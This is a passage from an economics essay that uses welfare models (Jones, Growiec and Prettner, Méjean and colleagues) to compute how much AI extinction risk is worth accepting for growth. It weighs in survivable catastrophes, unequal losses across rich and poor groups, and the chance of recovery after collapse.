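| Loss lasts 10 of 40 years | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Loss lasts 10 of 1,000 years | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Loss lasts 10 of 1,000 years, and q = 1% | 0.0106 | 0.0103 | 0.0102 |

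In the last row, q accounts for about 95% of A's κ. The three disasters become almost equally bad, although A's temporary loss is nearly three times C's. A difference in q of 0.04 percentage points would reverse their order. Even with η = 2 and equal life values, q would make up about four-fifths of A's total. If only people now alive count, then for disaster A the temporary loss matters more than a q of 1%, so equity weights keep much of their effect.

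The formula treats permanent collapse as equal to extinction, which may be too severe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines irreversible collapse as the permanent loss of the conditions needed to restore civilisation, even though people survive. Societies can recover without rebuilding today's institutions if they regain the capacity for a viable future. For the 50–90% collapse described earlier, κ was 0.42, assuming η = 1 and that people below the subsistence floor die. If the permanent version of that collapse were also valued at 0.42 instead of 1, a 1% chance of it would add about 0.004 to κ instead of 0.01.

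### What is known about recovery

Estimates of q rely on reasoning about how survivors would fare, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, examined whether collapse could lead fairly directly to extinction. In a companion article, Rodriguez considered a slower route, in which technology stagnates indefinitely and some later event causes extinction. An estimate that covered only the direct route would leave out part of q.

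According to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), as few as 300 survivors could eventually restore the world's population. At 1% growth a year, reaching 8 billion would take about 1,700 years. That would be a brief interruption in a million-year future, but longer than the whole future in the 1,000-year illustration.

Extinction after a collapse can be unlikely even if each surviving group will probably die out, as long as the groups' fates are independent. If survivors live in 80 separate groups and each has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. A 5% chance of a shared cause that kills every group would put q, the chance of extinction after a collapse, above 5%. Hostile AI systems that kept pursuing survivors would be such a cause, but a failed payments network would not.

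*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers smaller disasters. It uses forecasts of events that kill 10% of humanity to set an upper limit on the risk of being knocked "back to the stone age", on the grounds that most such events would probably not change civilisation's course permanently. This is also a judgement rather than a measured recovery rate. Europe's population recovered over roughly two centuries after the Black Death killed at least a third of it, but medieval Europe did not depend on global supplies of fuel, fertiliser and electronics.

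Unequal damage may help humanity recover. Rodriguez's research, as Wiblin and Harris summarise it, suggests that catastrophes often leave some regions largely unaffected. Those regions could preserve knowledge and industry and help others rebuild. Unequal damage can therefore raise the equity-weighted loss while lowering q. Disasters A and B cost the same in dollars, and with a 1,000-year future, A's greater inequality adds about 0.0002 to κ. If sparing the rich countries also cut q from 1% to 0.97%, A would be less bad than B.

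Recovery also depends on which regions escape. Rich countries have more of the factories and specialists needed to restore advanced technology, while poorer farming regions may feed themselves more easily after an infrastructure failure. Nobody appears to have estimated how the distribution of losses between countries changes q, so it would be a mistake to assume a catastrophe with more equal losses is safer.

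### Inequality aversion in a model of climate catastrophe

Aurélie Méjean, Antonin Pottier, Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber have written a series of papers on how inequality aversion affects policy when a catastrophe could cut the future short. *When opposites attract*, by Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, compares 250 limits on total carbon dioxide emissions between 2015 and 2250. The strictest is 400 billion tonnes, consistent with 1.5 °C of warming, and the loosest is 5,800 billion tonnes, which leads to more than 6 °C.

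In their model, extinction has a yearly probability of

0.1% + b × (warming in °C − 1)

once warming passes 1 °C. The parameter b is the extra risk from each further degree. No data exist for estimating it, so the researchers try values from zero to 10% a year.

They then calculate welfare for each possible extinction date as N^β × A, where N is the number of people who will ever have lived by that date and A is their average utility above the level at which life is barely worth living. They average the results, weighted by the probability of each date. Welfare depends on total well-being when β = 1, so additional good lives increase it, and only on average well-being when β = 0. They vary η from 1 to 4.5 and do not discount future people merely for living later.

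When warming does not affect extinction risk, a higher η favours looser limits because it gives less weight to damage to richer future generations, as in the carbon-cost studies. With η at 1.7 or more, the best policy allows at least 3 °C of warming.

An extremely small link between warming and extinction changes this. With b at one in ten million per year, even a century at 10 °C of warming lowers the chance of survival only from 90.479% to 90.471%, but with η = 2.5 and β = 0.5, the best limit falls from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tonnes. If β is above zero, both a low η (near 1) and a high η (above 3) can support limits close to 2 °C, while values in between favour looser limits.

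A planner with low η wants strict limits because they protect many rich future people. To a planner with high η, looser limits look especially bad because an early extinction would mean that fewer people ever lived and that they were poorer on average. This result depends on valuing population size. If β = 0, a higher η still makes looser limits preferable when b is this small.

An earlier version, *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017), separates the two effects behind the reversal. Raising η lowers the value of avoiding extinction, but it also reduces the welfare lost to the policy. The first effect changes faster at low values of η, and the second at high values. With β = 0.1 and b at one in a million, the preferred policy in the model is 2 °C for η up to 1, 3 °C from 1.5 to 2.5, and 2 °C again from 3 upwards.

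The catastrophe in these two versions is extinction, so it leaves no impoverished survivors. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) instead models a sharp fall in population and consumption per person. A high η again supports strict policy, here because it gives more weight to the catastrophic outcome and less to ordinary climate damage suffered by richer generations. This version is the closest to an AI catastrophe that people survive. If poor countries suffered the largest losses, a high η would give the outcome even more weight.

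The most useful lesson for AI is that a tiny chance of catastrophe can outweigh ordinary economic damage, as q does in the calculations above. The values of η at which policy reverses do not carry over to AI, for two reasons. First, the two versions that model extinction use η to compare generations, and everyone within a generation consumes the same amount, so there are no rich and poor countries. Second, cutting emissions takes income from people today, while slowing AI would mostly give up income that would have made later people richer. A high η gives that income less weight unless it would have reached the poor.

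A very high risk of extinction can reverse the advice. When each degree of warming adds 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of extinction, Méjean and colleagues find that the best policy is to loosen the limits and consume more now, because later generations are unlikely to exist. A model of AI risk could produce the same result if the danger were very large and precautions hardly reduced it.

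## How much extinction risk is worth taking for growth once catastrophes are weighted

In the published models that weigh growth against extinction risk, a gamble on AI ends in either prosperity or extinction. Adding a catastrophe that people survive lowers the acceptable extinction risk, because survivors lose part of what they have and miss the growth they hoped for.

### Jones's trade-off step by step

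In the first of two models by Jones, the planner who chooses how long to run a powerful AI should continue for another year as long as

yearly growth > yearly extinction risk × value of a life-year.

Suppose growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, a figure that Jones calls "completely made up". The planner should stop taking the risk when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. For the average American today, it is worth six. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of a life-year rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% cumulative risk of extinction. With γ = 2, extra consumption loses its value much sooner, so the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a cumulative risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, the planner never starts, because 2% times six is 12%, which already exceeds the 10% growth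 rate.

Jones's second model offers a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never using it. All the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Let U(no AI) be total discounted welfare without AI, and U(AI) be total welfare if the world adopts AI and survives. Adoption is worthwhile if

(1 − extinction risk) × U(AI) > U(no AI),

so the acceptable extinction risk is

1 − U(no AI) / U(AI).

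With γ = 2, for example, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average. Future utility is discounted at 2% a year, half because people are impatient and half because they may die. A constant utility of 7 would be worth 7 / 0.02 = 350. The term 1/c reduces that total, but it shrinks as consumption grows. At the ordinary growth rate of 2%, it subtracts 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325. At 10% growth, it subtracts 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The largest extinction risk worth taking for the faster growth is therefore 1 − 325 / 341.7, or 4.9%.

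| Curvature of utility (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility has an upper limit and Americans are already close to it, so even infinite consumption adds little. Longer lives add much more because the extra years directly offset the risk of death, however rich people already are. Halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

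In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing whenever the AI is off. Houlden's online post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* instead assumes ordinary growth of 2% in those years, so the benefit of AI is only the consumption it adds to what people would have had without it. The post also spreads the extinction risk over time. With these changes, when utility is close to logarithmic, the best running time for an AI that brings 10% growth falls from 37 years to 15.

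### Safety spending and p(doom)

Jones's 2025 paper takes the arrival of AI as given and examines how much to spend on making it safer. If s is the share of GDP that goes to safety, the best amount satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × extinction risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

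In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When Jones solved the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in these results.

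The spending model represents catastrophe only as a chance of death. Lashkari (2025) raised the possibility of existential catastrophes that do not end in death, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of economic and political power, in the conference slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*.

The extinction equivalent (κ) can be used to include catastrophes short of extinction. Suppose that, besides the 1% extinction risk, there is a 10% chance of a permanent disaster A, whose κ is 0.056, and that the same spending helps prevent both. The combined danger is equivalent to an extinction risk of 1% + 10% × 0.056 = 1.56%. Jones finds that the best spending is 15.8% of GDP for a 1% risk and 23.2% for a 2% risk, so a 1.56% risk would justify spending about a fifth of GDP. This estimate is rough because it combines a κ based on logarithmic utility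 with a spending model that uses γ = 2.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how high a probability of extinction a planner should tolerate if AI takes over economic decisions and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the limit is 0.28% if extinction would come immediately. With logarithmic utility, it is 45%. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would accept it only if humanity had at least 196 more years, or 42 with logarithmic utility.

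Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% on extinction risk is far below Jones's 4.9%, even though Jones assumes a higher γ. Much of the difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum, at which utility is zero. Setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum reproduces their results, but it also makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption when γ = 1.5. If a year of life were worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's work, the same growth rates, discount rate and γ would give a limit of about 16%. The 0.28% limit is therefore weak evidence that people would refuse almost any risk.

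Growiec and Prettner count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as doom, even if people survive. They also describe a survivable disaster, in which an AI that runs the whole economy stops working and people have to rebuild with whatever technology they can recover. They do not calculate how bad that would be.

### Adding a catastrophe that people survive

A short formula can include both dangers. It uses logarithmic utility, which corresponds to η = 1, and four quantities:

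- **B** is the value of a life-year without AI, measured in years of consumption.
- **g** is the average gain in the logarithm of consumption if AI succeeds.
- **ℓ** is the average loss in the logarithm of consumption in the catastrophe.
- **π** is the probability of the catastrophe.

The averages count every person equally. This gives the same result as applying equity weights with η = 1 and correcting for large losses. Using AI has three possible outcomes, one of which is extinction, with probability x.

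| Outcome | Probability | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | x | 0 |
| Catastrophe that people survive | π | B − ℓ |
| Success | 1 − x − π | B + g |

Welfare without AI is B. At the acceptable limit, the gamble is exactly as good as doing without AI:

π(B − ℓ) + (1 − x − π)(B + g) = B.

Multiplying out the left side gives

(B + g) − π(g + ℓ) − x(B + g) = B.

Solving for x gives the acceptable extinction risk:

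x = [g − π(g + ℓ)] / (B + g).

The catastrophe costs g + ℓ because survivors lose ℓ and also miss the gain g.

Suppose AI would double everyone's consumption in the three-group world, so g is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. Let B be 5 and π be 10%, and let the catastrophe's losses be permanent. The deep collapse in the table is the one described earlier, with losses of 50%, 70% and 90%. It destroys 59% of world consumption, so the table also includes a disaster in which everyone loses 59%.

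| Catastrophe with a 10% probability | Average log loss (ℓ) | Acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.2% |
| C (rich lose the largest share) | 0.10 | 10.8% |
| B (everyone loses 15%) | 0.16 | 10.7% |
| A (poor lose the largest share) | 0.28 | 10.5% |
| Everyone loses 59% | 0.90 | 9.4% |
| Deep collapse | 1.41 | 8.5% |

Most of the fall from 12.2% in the first three disasters comes from the missed growth. A 10% chance that AI fails to deliver any growth, without making anyone poorer, would by itself lower the limit to 11.0%. Disaster B's losses lower it by another 0.3 percentage points, and the unequal distribution of losses in disaster A lowers it by a further 0.2. Unequal damage matters more in the deep collapse, where it lowers the limit by 0.9 points compared with an equal loss of 59% across countries.

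Deaths lower the limit further. The limit of 8.5% applies if poor people survive the deep collapse on $200 a year. If everyone with less than $500 died instead, the limit would be 7.3%. If disaster A also killed 5% of every income group, its limit would fall from 10.5% to 10.1%.

These figures treat a death in a survivable catastrophe as equal to one person's share of extinction, as Jones does. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give a reason to value the two differently. Having children can partly or fully offset the danger of one's own death, depending on how much people care about their descendants, but it can't offset human extinction. If extinction is worse for this reason, B in the denominator should be higher than the value used for deaths in the catastrophe, which lowers the acceptable risk.

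The same addition is possible in Jones's full model. If U(catastrophe) is total welfare after a disaster that people survive, the limit becomes

1 − U(no AI) / U(AI) − π × [1 − U(catastrophe) / U(AI)].

In Jones's case with γ = 2 and 10% growth, adding a 10% chance of a permanent 15% loss followed by ordinary growth of 2% lowers the limit on acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to about 4.3%. This calculation includes only one average American, so it cannot be used to distinguish disasters A, B and C.

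### When only the rich group gains

So far we have assumed that AI doubles everyone's consumption. Suppose instead that it doubles only the rich group's consumption and leaves everyone else's unchanged. World consumption still rises by 58%, from $104 trillion to $164 trillion. But only one person in eight benefits, so the average log gain is 0.693 / 8 = 0.087.

With no survivable catastrophe, the acceptable extinction risk is now 1.70% instead of 12.2%. Adding a 10% chance of a disaster lowers it to 1.34% for disaster C, 1.21% for disaster B and 0.98% for disaster A. Disaster A thus cuts the acceptable risk by 42%, compared with 14% when everyone gains. With a 10% chance of the deep collapse, no extinction risk is acceptable.

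An analyst who weighted the losses in disaster A correctly but measured the benefit of AI by the rise in average consumption would get a limit of 7.0%, about seven times too high. That figure would be right only if everyone's consumption rose by 58%, but here seven people in eight gain nothing. An analyst must therefore weight gains and losses by the same rule.

### Would poorer people accept more risk?

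Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to accept risk from AI because extra consumption is worth more to them, but their deeper losses from a catastrophe should make them more cautious.

Applying the two-hazard formula to each group separately shows which effect is stronger. The table gives the extinction risk each group would accept if AI doubled the group's consumption. It uses the life-year values found earlier under logarithmic utility (6.4 years' consumption for the rich group, 4.4 for the middle group and 3.0 for the poor group). The last two columns include a 10% chance of a permanent catastrophe.

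| Group | No survivable catastrophe | Disaster A | Deep collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 9.8% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Middle | 13.6% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| Poor | 18.7% | 15.5% | 10.6% |

Poor people would accept almost twice as much extinction risk as rich people even with disaster A, in which the poor lose 40% of their consumption and the rich lose 10%. Their greater willingness to gamble outweighs their larger losses. They would accept less extinction risk than rich people only if the probability of disaster A were above 42%, or that of the deep collapse above about 15%.

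The result also holds only if poor people share in the growth. If AI doubles the rich group's consumption and there is a 10% chance of disaster A, poor people's consumption would have to rise by at least 46% for them to accept as much extinction risk as the rich, and by about 6% for them to accept any. If the 10% chance is of the deep collapse instead, they would need a gain of at least 29% to accept any extinction risk. If AI brings them nothing, they should reject the gamble however small the extinction risk is.

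With logarithmic utility, doubling consumption adds the same amount to anyone's utility. In the table, poor people accept more risk only because their life-years are worth fewer years of their own consumption. If a life-year were worth five years of a person's own consumption in every group, rich people would accept more risk than poor people. With a 10% chance of disaster A, poor people would then accept an extinction risk of 10.1% and rich people 10.8%.

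There is evidence against the pattern Jones assumes. Lashkari cites studies in which the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5–1% when income is 1% higher. In the usual model, that percentage is

γ + 1 / (value of a life-year).

If a life-year is worth six years' consumption, the studies imply a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Logarithmic utility would require the value of a life to rise by about 1.17% for each 1% rise in income, which is above Lashkari's range.

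If the value of a life rises less than proportionally with income, a poor person's life is worth more years of their own consumption than a rich person's is. The next table shows how this affects the risk that each group would accept to double its consumption, assuming no survivable catastrophe. Each row sets the value of a life-year at six years' consumption for the average American.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | Rich | Middle | Poor |
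|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 13.6% | 18.7% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 55.6% | Any risk |

Poor people are the most cautious group when γ = 0.5, but when γ = 2 they would accept even certain extinction because of the negative life values described earlier. The dividing line is a γ of about 0.83, where a life-year is worth six years' consumption at every income.

The estimates that Lashkari cites are mostly below that line. Córdoba and Ripoll similarly estimate that a life is worth more years of income in Zimbabwe than in Luxembourg. The claim that poorer people would accept larger gambles therefore depends heavily on the chosen utility function, and a planner should not assume it without evidence from the people concerned. Their preferences may not affect the decision. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make it, and suggest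 that these people are unusually willing to take existential risks.

### Changing the value of life, probability and duration

The next table returns to a single limit for the whole three-group world, with η = 1 and AI doubling everyone's consumption. Each row changes one assumption from the main case, in which B is 5, π is 10% and the catastrophe is permanent.

| Assumption | No survivable catastrophe | C | B | A | Deep collapse |
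|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 12.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Life-year worth 3 years' consumption | 18.8% | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.1% | 13.1% |
| Life-year worth 10 years' consumption | 6.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Catastrophe has a 2% probability | 12.2% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| Catastrophe has a 15% probability | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| Catastrophe has a 30% probability | 12.2% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 1.1% |
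| Losses last 10 of 40 years, and the growth never comes | 12.2% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| Losses last 10 of 40 years, and the growth then comes | 12.2% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.7% | 11.2% |

The value of a life-year has the largest effect on the limit on acceptable extinction risk, but it doesn't affect the percentage by which a survivable catastrophe lowers that limit. It changes every entry in a row by the same proportion, so Disaster A lowers the limit by 14% whether a life-year is worth 3 or 10 years' consumption.

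Estimates of π are poor. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15% risk of catastrophe in a model of two states racing to build superintelligence. The figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38–51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The model combines civilisational collapse and extinction in a single loss, so 15% is probably too high for π, which covers only disasters that people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts of 2% and 10% do not measure π either, since they include extinction and leave out purely economic collapses such as disaster A.

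A catastrophe that ends after ten years lowers the limit much less than a permanent one, especially if the promised growth still arrives. But a small chance that people never recover also matters. If the losses in disaster A last ten years and the growth never comes, a 1% chance that the disaster ends in extinction lowers the limit by about 0.09 percentage points. The limits for disasters A and B then differ by only about 0.05 points.

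### Raising inequality aversion to 2

In Jones's model, a higher γ makes the planner more cautious, but in an unequal world raising η can have the opposite effect, depending on how the planner values lives. The table uses both conventions compared earlier. In the deep collapse, everyone left with less than $500 a year is assumed to die.

| Inequality aversion and life values | No survivable catastrophe | C | B | A | Deep collapse |
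|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 12.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| η = 2, life-year worth five times own consumption | 9.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| η = 2, life-year worth five times world-average consumption | 21.1% | 18.7% | 18.2% | 16.8% | 13.2% |

If each life is worth five times that person's own consumption, raising η from 1 to 2 lowers the limit on acceptable extinction risk, as it does for Jones, because doubling consumption is then worth half a year's consumption to each person instead of 0.69 of a year's. If all lives have the same value, the same increase in η raises the limit to 21.1%, because poor people's gains receive very large weights while their lives do not. Equal life values may be fairer, but with η = 2 they also make a planner more willing to risk everyone's life for growth.

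That willingness disappears if only the rich group gains. With η = 2 and no survivable catastrophe, the acceptable extinction risk is 0.27% if all lives are valued equally and 0.10% if each life is valued at five times the person's own consumption. A 10% chance of disaster A, B or C reduces both limits to zero, and for disaster A a chance of about 1% is enough.
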